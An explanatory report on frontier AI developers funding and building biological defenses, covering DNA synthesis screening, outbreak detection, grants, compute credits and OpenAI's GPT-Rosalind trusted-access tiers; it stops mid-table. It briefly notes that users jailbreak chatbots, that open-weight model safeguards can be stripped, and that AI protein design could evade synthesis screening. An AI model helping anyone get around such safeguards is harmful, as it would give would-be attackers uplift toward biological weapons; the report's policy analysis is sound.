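# AI developers funding and building defenses against biological threats

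## What societal biodefense is and why AI developers turned to it

Societal biodefense is protection against biological threats through measures outside AI models. It includes checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early outbreak detection, masks and clean indoor air, vaccines and drugs, and emergency response. Governments, hospitals and companies that sell DNA have long done most of this work. Since 2025, some frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to help pay for and build these defenses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has done the most. It says it is doing this because AI may soon give people with little training real help in making biological weapons, and the safeguards in its own products cannot deal with that danger alone.

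### The layers of defense

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought together more than 50 experts on AI and biology. The participants favored several layers of protection because any single safeguard could fail, the Federation reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). A deliberately made pathogen would meet the layers in roughly the following order.

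The first defense is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones, and check who the customer is, before they make anything. They have usually paid for this themselves because screening began as a voluntary industry practice. Hopkins (2026) traces its path into government policy in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. On November 5, 2026, the US government required researchers who receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, and the agency in charge has no assured budget for the job, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report that draws on the journal *Science*. The rules don't cover privately funded buyers, and only Congress can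 close that gap, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of DNA and benchtop-device providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, as Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

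If a pathogen gets past that point, early detection is meant to find the outbreak while it is still small. Doctors report unusual cases, and health agencies test wastewater or air. Some laboratories use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a pathogen no one was looking for. Governments pay for most of this work, with uneven results. BioWatch, the US program for detecting a biological release in cities, often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the system lost much of its credibility as a result.

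Protective equipment and clean air limit the spread of disease, even before a vaccine exists. Respirators protect people who must keep working near the sick, while ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or inactivate germs in shared rooms. Hospitals and other employers buy most of the protective equipment, governments keep reserve stocks, and building owners pay for cleaning the air.

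Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostics used against a biological threat. Pharmaceutical companies develop them, but a product for a disease that may never appear has few ordinary customers, so governments usually fund the research and buy the stockpile.

Response, the layer used when the others have failed or come too late, consists of tracing contacts, treating patients, distributing supplies and keeping essential services running. National and local governments and hospitals pay for most of it. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays *New York Times* reporting, reports that the Trump administration cut some US biodefense funding and that key federal posts were left empty.

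### Safeguards inside the model

Before turning to societal biodefense, AI developers began with in-model safeguards, the measures a developer applies to its own model and service. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025). The company trains its models to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer sensitive but legitimate questions only in general terms, without step-by-step instructions. Automated monitors block responses that look unsafe and pass some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI can suspend an account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who stole them could run the model without these controls.

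Even when such measures work well, they cover only one company's model and leave most of the problem unsolved. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, or can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and remove its safeguards. Users also jailbreak models by finding phrasings that get around the restrictions. SFist reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said the company added safeguards after his tests but that he found them insufficient. Chatbot refusals also offer no protection against viruses that jump from animals to people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2025 meeting, the experts there called model-level measures necessary but insufficient, and thought the most practical steps available were just outside the model, such as DNA screening.

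### The events of 2025

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first to act. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of rules, requires stricter protections for more capable models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It had released all its earlier models under the baseline, ASL-2. ASL-3 combines deployment measures to prevent the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. The deployment measures include classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful material. The security measures include more than 100 controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had not established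 that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections, but adopted them because it could not yet rule that out.

That announcement concerned only Anthropic's own model. In a post on June 18, OpenAI also addressed risks from other developers' models. It expected its own coming models to reach High capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for severe risks. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. Most of the post describes OpenAI's own safeguards, but toward the end it warns that other organizations might take fewer precautions, and that the world might soon face widely accessible AI with biological skill alongside easier access to synthesis tools. OpenAI therefore called on the public and private sectors to strengthen "our society's biological defenses outside of AI models", and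 named DNA screening, early detection of new pathogens, hardened infrastructure and investment in biosecurity.

That passage is the clearest early statement of why a developer would spend money on defenses it does not control. Alongside the protective argument, OpenAI openly stated its commercial interest. It wrote that safety and security were becoming sectors that "will pencil out for investors" and that it would be "actively involved in accelerating this", a promise it later acted on by taking stakes in biosecurity startups. It also wanted closer ties with the US and allied governments, and announced a biodefense summit for July.

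On July 17 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and treated it as High capability. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI's recent models had gradually approached this threshold, and the company chose to assume that this one had crossed it. NTI praised the choice as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. The same month, scientists and policy experts signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, an executive of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience and an Anthropic employee. The signatories warned that AI could both lower the barriers for unskilled attackers and raise the harm that skilled ones can do. AI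 might also weaken defenses, they warned, by helping attackers evade screening and surveillance or by making existing drugs less useful.

Anthropic also became more interested in outside defenses. By November 2026, it and OpenAI had together committed up to £200 million to a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

### How strong the evidence of uplift is

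Both companies acted because they suspected biological uplift, the added ability that an AI system gives a person to carry out biological work, here mainly harmful work. Much of the alarm came from written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about failed experiments, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who had a model to help them scored 28%, which is higher than the experts but about half of what the models scored alone. Beginners evidently fail to draw out much of what a model can do.

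The best evidence on how large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) affect novices' laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their group, the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, using harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and an inventory of supplies, but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a short course in using LLMs.

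Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks, the study's main measure (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. People with LLMs were also further along at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that LLM access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean LLMs hindered people, to 2.62.

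The researchers had sized the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would finish. So few did that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if LLMs had doubled the odds of success. As the team wrote in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, one or two lucky participants could change the comparison. The null result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on complete beginners, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

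The trial had other limits. A real attempt would have been harder, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. But the trial may also understate how much LLMs could help, because participants had only four hours of training with them, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image to the model, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

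The models may have helped so little partly because they gave bad advice. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models were frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The more familiar explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire by doing it, and both groups of participants did rate YouTube as more useful than any single LLM. That lack of skill will persist, but developers train wrong answers out of each new model, so the result may not stay reassuring for long.

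Newer findings have not settled the matter. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the laboratory trial alongside a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its models had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic was rating its own models, and no public laboratory trial supports the ratings. In November 2026 the developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with the existing model Kimi K3 by having novices write plans on paper. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an outlier and that nobody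 tested the plans in a laboratory. I give this result some weight only because so few such tests are published.

### Whether the threat is overstated

Some writers think this evidence doesn't justify the level of alarm. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, grants that LLMs help with research and planning, but points out that building a weapon requires many physical steps to succeed in sequence. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%, and better odds on one or two of them barely change that. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that very few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the skill. After expert testers complained in 2026 about chatbots' answers, Google, OpenAI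 and Anthropic responded with the related argument that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, SFist reports.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio disputes the point about public information. He told Transformer that typing a question and getting everything pulled together is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds to the point about motive. He argues that people today rarely have both the skill and the malice, and that a tool that supplies the skill to anyone removes that protection.

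Olvera's arithmetic is sound, but by the same arithmetic, if help raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 70%, the chance of finishing would rise from about 0.8% to about 8%. So the dispute depends on whether AI helps with one or two steps or a little with nearly all of them. The Active Site trial partly supports each side, since the LLM group got further at almost every step but no more of its members finished than in the comparison group. Automation could make AI's help matter more, because robots could do work that otherwise requires practiced hands. OpenAI's GPT-5 has already run 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, though that was legitimate protein research in a professional facility.

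The trial also studied beginners, who may have the least to gain. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI expected the largest benefit for graduate students and researchers entering a new field, who already have laboratory experience and can tell a bad answer from a good one. They thought beginners would still lack practical skill, and that the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. No comparable trial has yet measured uplift among such students and researchers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project.

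This uncertainty weakens the case for in-model safeguards more than the case for societal biodefense. A classifier that blocks biology questions inconveniences legitimate scientists, and it is worthwhile only if someone would otherwise have used the answers to do harm. Vaccines and prepared hospitals are useful in any pandemic. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and that she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made.

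## The investments and grants

In June 2025, OpenAI promised to help speed up private investment in safety and security. It backed a biosecurity startup that October and led another's first large funding round in November. Most of the grants came in 2026, and the largest came from a separate organization with nearly the same name as OpenAI.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that oversees the OpenAI company, holds a stake in it and makes its own grants. News outlets often call both of them OpenAI. For example, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) is about the Foundation's money. The company has bought startup equity, which may one day earn a profit, while the Foundation has given grants, which recipients don't repay. The company also makes small grants and gives away credits, which let recipients use its models and computers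 for free.

The table lists the main payments and commitments through October 2026. Where several investors took part, the amount is their combined total.

| Date | Payer | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2023 | AI Safety Fund (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies) | Research groups | Over $10 million for all subjects; biology share undisclosed | Grants, mostly to test what AI models can do |
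| October 2025 | OpenAI, Founders Fund, Lux Capital | Valthos | $30 million; OpenAI's share undisclosed | Equity in a maker of threat-detection software |
| November 2025 | OpenAI (lead), Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years, Halcyon Futures | Red Queen Bio | $15 million; OpenAI's share undisclosed | Equity in a developer of medical countermeasures |
| June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Organizations not yet named | Over $130 million across four areas; biology share undisclosed | Grants for "AI resilience" |
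| August 2026 | OpenAI company | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Undisclosed part of $1 million, plus credits | Grant to study how countries can share information on AI and biological risk |
| August 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio Detection | $17.2 million | Grant for faster metagenomic sequencing |
| October 2026 | OpenAI company | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million in computing and model credits | Early detection, vaccines and treatments |
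| October 2026 | Anthropic | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support | Early detection, vaccines and treatments |

OpenAI and its Foundation have put between $17 million and $63 million in cash into biodefense, not counting the AI Safety Fund and the Foundation's unnamed grants. The total is uncertain because only the SecureBio grant is an exact cash sum from one payer to one recipient for biodefense alone. The two startups raised $45 million between them, but other investors supplied an unknown part of it. OpenAI's August grant program totaled $1 million in cash, and most of its projects were unrelated to biology.

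### Valthos and Red Queen Bio

Valthos, a New York company, is developing AI software to detect and counter biological threats, including ones designed with the help of AI. It raised $30 million from OpenAI and two venture capital firms, Founders Fund and Lux Capital. Some reports, including Leodex's *OpenAI launches biodefense program with $30M Valthos investment*, mistakenly credit the whole sum to OpenAI. In OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats*, an AI-generated summary says OpenAI invested $30 million "alongside" the other two firms, which could be misread as OpenAI's contribution alone. TechInformed identifies the investor as OpenAI's Startup Fund. A venture fund can hold outsiders' money, so OpenAI itself may not have provided all the money credited to it.

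The $15 million for Red Queen Bio was likewise the total for a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares. OpenAI led the round, and three other firms also invested. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and often invests the most.

Red Queen Bio plans to identify biological threats that AI could make possible and prepare medical countermeasures in advance, TechInformed reports. It uses leading AI models, automated laboratories and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results. Seetharaman reports in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that the company will also run more traditional laboratory experiments. It is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. Co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi wants defenses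 to grow at least as fast as attempts to misuse AI. He said that biological capabilities had advanced faster than he and his colleagues expected.

The startup is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose managers must also consider wider public interests. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised the startup on the deal, says it works with AI developers to identify new risks. OpenAI therefore owns part of a company that may also work with it.

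OpenAI already had ties to Red Queen Bio, which grew out of Helix Nano, a developer of mRNA treatments. Helix Nano had helped OpenAI create tests of biological risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, a member of its board, had both invested in Helix Nano, and each received shares in Red Queen Bio as part of the transaction. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had an indirect stake through the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI valued Kwon's stake at less than $2,500, but Seetharaman reports no value for the other two holdings. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict approved the investment, and that Altman, Seligman and Kwon took no part in the decision.

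Kwon said OpenAI would consider backing other startups working on similar problems. He described technology as one of the best ways to reduce risk, a view that would probably lead a technology company to prefer this kind of spending.

The products Valthos and Red Queen Bio announced in 2025 were still plans, and investors' funding is not evidence that they work. The sums suit early development. Fifteen million dollars can pay for a small team and much laboratory work, but it is far too little to take a new vaccine through large human trials.

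### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges

The Foundation gained access to much larger resources when OpenAI reorganized its ownership in the fall of 2025. By December it had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the risks of more capable AI. AI resilience includes biodefense. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money.

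In March 2026, the chair of the Foundation's board, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That money would also pay for work on jobs and for community programs, which fall outside the $25 billion commitment. Even if all of it counted toward the commitment, fulfilling it at a steady $1 billion a year would take 25 years. Taylor also said the Foundation would grow quickly that year, so later spending may be faster.

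Taylor named biosecurity as one of three initial subjects within AI resilience, alongside the safety of AI models and AI's effects on children. He wanted better preparation for both natural outbreaks and those that AI makes possible. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation to lead the program.

Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in June 2026 the program had more than $130 million in grants close to completion. By then the program had added cybersecurity as a fourth subject, and Zaremba did not say how much each subject would get. The $130 million is therefore not a biodefense budget, and the $25 billion is even less of one.

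Zaremba wants the biology grants to give priority to defenses that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, because people could use AI to create many different threats. He listed three kinds of work. Prevention would make it harder for malicious people to get the expertise, equipment and materials they need. Detection would find and track new outbreaks earlier. Defense would improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. Together, these cover most of the layers of protection that experts want outside AI models.

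Zaremba bases his case for the program on a comparison between AI and electricity. Early electrical systems caused fires and electrocuted people, and they became safe only after others developed insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies and a national electrical code. He wrote that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on alignment, the technical challenge of making AI systems do what people intend. He still considers alignment central but now sees it as only one part of the problem. The comparison is weaker for biodefense because an attacker, unlike an electrical fault, can study a defense and look for gaps.

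Zaremba promised to share the grants publicly soon, but a full list of the biology grantees has been hard to find. On October 1, 2026, none of the recent posts on the OpenAI Foundation's home page was a list of biosecurity grants, and the link for the latest on AI resilience still led to Zaremba's June essay. The same day, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named all 163 American nonprofits that would share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism.

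The difference may be justified, since some biosecurity projects are sensitive and some contracts may not have been final. But without the list, nobody outside the Foundation can tell how much of the $130 million is for biology, or whether any of it pays for the protective equipment and clean air that Zaremba mentioned. None of the named recipients works mainly on either.

The Foundation's medical research grants are easier to trace. It announced a first $100 million for life sciences in April 2026 and added more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). One of the funded projects, OpenADMET, will create open data to help predict how the body absorbs and distributes drugs. Some of the datasets concern epidemiology and might help in an outbreak, but the program's purpose is to speed up research on many diseases, so counting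 it as biodefense would be misleading. The two announcements total at least $225 million, about 13 times the one biodefense grant whose amount is public.

### What the SecureBio grant pays for

That grant went to the detection team of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also evaluates AI models. The team uses metagenomic sequencing on wastewater and nasal swabs because conventional tests look for listed pathogens, and someone could engineer a pathogen that matches none of them.

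SecureBio says the system works but is slow. About fourteen days pass between taking a sample and having a result that anyone could act on. The $17.2 million is meant to cut this to three days within a year. Staff collect a sample and take it to the laboratory, where they turn its genetic material into a form that a sequencing machine can read, a step called library preparation. After sequencing, software searches the data for anything suspicious and an AI system helps analyze what it flags. SecureBio expects to save most of the time through better transport, more automation, parallel processing and quicker access to large amounts of computing power, little of which requires new science.

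The grant should also allow SecureBio to do more sequencing. It aims to average 80 billion read pairs a week, each made up of two short stretches of genetic code read from the same fragment. More reads improve the chance of noticing a pathogen that is still rare. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has processed far fewer because flow cells, the disposable parts in which sequencing takes place, are expensive, so much of this part of the grant will pay for supplies. SecureBio also plans to collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

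Some of the money will pay for a search for the system's failures. The team will check whether it consistently misses any class of virus, and will hire outside consultants to look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. These tests matter because a fast system that misses certain viruses could give false reassurance.

SecureBio aims to use the grant to prove that rapid detection is possible and to show governments and philanthropies what a larger system would cost. A system large enough to protect a country would need significantly more money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and others supported the expansion of wastewater sequencing before OpenAI's money arrived. The Foundation is paying to speed up this existing project, which is more likely to succeed than an untested idea. SecureBio says that the grant can fund only detection and that the staff who evaluate AI models have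 separate leaders and budgets.

### The grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative

The OpenAI company's grants are much smaller. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 applicants for a program on the economic and social effects of AI. The winners will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Most of the projects study subjects such as taxes, jobs and government. Only NTI's project is about biological threats.

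NTI's share is undisclosed, but an equal division would give each project about $71,000 in cash. OpenAI says the projects can also get up to $1 million in credits between them. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* instead reports up to $1 million in credits for each recipient, or as much as $14 million in all, but OpenAI's account of its own program is safer to follow.

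NTI will use this money to study whether organizations in different countries can legally and securely share information about what AI models can do in biology, what risks they pose and how to reduce them. Hayley Severance, a deputy vice president at NTI, told Scientific American that differences in rules between jurisdictions cause confusion when laboratories want to share information. Model developers and biosecurity experts may not know what they are allowed to discuss. NTI will first look for legal barriers and possible ways past them, then design a basic system for sharing information. It plans to use its credits to label information so that it can analyze more.

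The project is a six-month feasibility study, with results due in 2027. A working international system would need the cooperation of governments and rival AI companies, which a grant of this size cannot secure. Still, a small grant can be good value if legal uncertainty is what keeps people from talking.

### Credits instead of cash

The largest commitments solely for biodefense went to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit the British government announced on October 24, 2026. Its first tasks are to detect threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical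 support.

Officials describe this as up to £300 million of backing, but Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' two-thirds is not cash. Each company sets the price of its own models, so a £1 credit may cost it a good deal less than £1 to honor. The lab can spend the credits only on that company's services, not on salaries, rent, or laboratory supplies like the flow cells that have held back SecureBio. To pay for those, the lab has the government's money and any philanthropic donations it can attract.

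Credits can be very useful to a lab set up to apply advanced AI to biology, since it would otherwise have to buy the same services. Their value depends on how many of them the lab uses, which is hard to estimate because the announcement gave no director, site, start date or period over which the government would spend its £100 million.

OpenAI had already used this form of support in a program that gives vetted defenders access to its biology model, which it announced in May 2026 in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The company covers the cost of access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. The first users include developers of DNA-screening tools, so the program supports a layer of defense that the two startup investments don't directly address.

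### What other developers have funded

AI developers were jointly funding biosecurity research before OpenAI invested in startups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The fund started with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, managed it at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

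Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a later round that gave more than $5 million to 11 groups. The round also covered cybersecurity and AI agents, so only part of the money was for biology, and the Forum didn't list the size of each grant. The California Institute of Technology received a grant for BioSentinel, an AI tool to detect proteins that imitate dangerous ones. It could strengthen synthesis screening, because comparing sequences alone may miss a protein that does the same harm with a different sequence. Faculty AI, a British company, is automating the search for biosecurity weaknesses in AI models. SecureBio received money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm.

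Most of the fund's biology work has measured the danger. It paid SecureBio to create the Virology Capabilities Test, on which recent models scored far above human experts. It also paid the research company Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to take, as set out in Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum separately helped fund the Active Site laboratory trial with novices. This research helps developers decide which in-model safeguards they need, and it can show governments where to expect trouble. But it doesn't detect outbreaks or treat patients, so only a small part of the fund's biology work, such as BioSentinel, counts as societal biodefense.

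Outside the fund, Google's clearest contribution is to the British lab. Google DeepMind scientists will join research projects there, and the company will seek to provide access to Gemini and its specialized science models. The Cabinet Office did not give a monetary value for this contribution. Microsoft's known contribution is its support for the AI Safety Fund. The Forum does not list Meta or xAI as donors, though they may be spending separately.

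Anthropic may eventually have much more to give. In October 2026 it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, and its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline it has not yet disclosed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, a Reuters report, says the fund could support nonprofit donations, direct payments to particular groups and work on AI's effects on employment, but mentions no sum for biosecurity. The Defender's *Anthropic Eyes Pharma, Vaccines, Digital ID* claims that Anthropic's stock-market filings name biosecurity as one of the fund's purposes. The Defender is a partisan outlet hostile to vaccination programs, so its claim needs checking against the filings.

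The same article describes a four-year, $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, covering vaccine research and pandemic preparedness along with education and agriculture. Citing Reuters, it reports that Anthropic contributes mainly staff time and credits, while the Gates Foundation supplies funding and expertise. If that is right, Anthropic's two largest known commitments that touch on biodefense consist mostly of its own technology and labor, and other organizations provide most of the cash.

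## The summit, the national laboratories and access to biology models

Besides money and credits, OpenAI has offered biodefense researchers a summit, scientific collaborations and access to biology models that the general public cannot use.

### The July 2025 summit

OpenAI announced the summit in the June 2025 post where it warned that its coming models might help novices make biological weapons. It planned to invite "a select group of government researchers and NGOs" to share their progress, look for ways OpenAI's models could speed up research, and discuss dual-use risks, which arise when the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. OpenAI hoped to learn how advanced AI could support biodefense, from countermeasures to new treatments.

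OpenAI appears to have published no proceedings, list of participants or agreed next steps from the summit. The best available outside account is one sentence in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* by Teran, a consultant to NTI's biology program. She wrote that the summit explored biodefense applications of OpenAI's models and included "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. Her wording suggests, though only weakly, that the participants spent more time on the models' uses than on their dangers.

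It's therefore hard to credit the summit with any particular result. Before the summit, OpenAI was already working on the obvious candidate, trusted access, which means giving vetted institutions a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. In the June post, it said it was developing rules that would let such institutions use "maximally helpful models" for work on diagnostics, countermeasures and testing methods. The participants may have influenced those rules, but OpenAI hasn't said so. After the summit, Teran was still asking how OpenAI would vet researchers and balance their needs against security. OpenAI gave fuller answers in 2026, when it released a model made for biologists.

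### OpenAI's work with the national laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are laboratories of the US Department of Energy. They are best known for their work on nuclear weapons, but they also employ biologists and have supercomputers. They can test whether an AI model is dangerous, use it for their own science, or both.

Los Alamos has done both. Its work with OpenAI began in 2024 with a study of AI in wet labs, where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical samples. OpenAI described this work in a passage about assessing its models' dangers, alongside its plans to test whether AI helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks. By April 2026 the two were also exploring using AI to design proteins and catalysts (substances that speed up chemical reactions). One question is whether an AI system can alter a biological structure while preserving or improving the structure's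 function, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

That skill could produce better drugs, but it could also help someone hide a dangerous protein from synthesis screening. Los Alamos could therefore learn something about the risk even from scientific work meant to make a useful enzyme.

Livermore's researchers combine AI with supercomputing, simulation and laboratory tests to design possible medical countermeasures and judge which are worth pursuing. Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, said his team was examining whether OpenAI's tools could help scientists interpret complex data, choose stronger candidates and connect simulations with experimental results. He said such efforts "may help" build a scientific foundation for biodefense. In its account of the partnership, OpenAI doesn't mention Livermore testing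 the model for dangers.

Much less is known about Sandia. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) lists it with Los Alamos and Livermore as a place where OpenAI has deployed its technology, but doesn't describe the work. Sandia's researchers may be using the technology for something unrelated to biology, so this deployment shouldn't count as biodefense without more evidence.

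The laboratories are also part of OpenAI's wider business with the US government. Buntz mentions a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department and an agreement to distribute OpenAI's products through Amazon's cloud service for government customers. When OpenAI helps a laboratory prepare for an outbreak, it can also be building a relationship with a large customer.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. The model can review scientific literature, analyze genetic data, predict what a sequence does and help plan experiments. Its early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI presented it mainly as a tool for drug discovery and general biology. Six weeks later, the company launched a biodefense program around it.

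Most of the evidence of the model's abilities comes from OpenAI. In one test, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences so that the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. The model had to predict how sequences would function and then generate new ones. OpenAI compared the best of the model's ten attempts with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and at about the 84th for generation. This comparison favors the model if the experts had fewer tries.

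A later version of GPT-Rosalind was only somewhat better than GPT-5.5, the general model whose abilities it built on. It scored 63.2% on a test of help with real laboratory procedures, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. The difference was smaller in medicinal chemistry (27.5% against 25.1%) and long genomics problems (21.6% against 20.4%). Both models failed most of the problems in those two fields, so a defender who gets access still needs experts to check the answers.

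For many biologists, GPT-Rosalind's looser restrictions may be a bigger advantage than its specialized knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI chose to withhold detailed help with failed experiments from the general public, but it now lists such help among GPT-Rosalind's uses. A vaccine researcher could benefit from this help even if the model contained no more knowledge than the general one.

### How trusted access works

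OpenAI now offers several levels of access to its models for biological work:

| Level | Models | Who can use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | General models | Anyone who follows OpenAI's rules | Only high-level answers on sensitive biology |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | General models | Vetted organizations | Only the research described in the approved application |
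| Rosalind Discovery | GPT-Rosalind 5.5 | Approved organizations | Stricter monitoring than in Rosalind Research |
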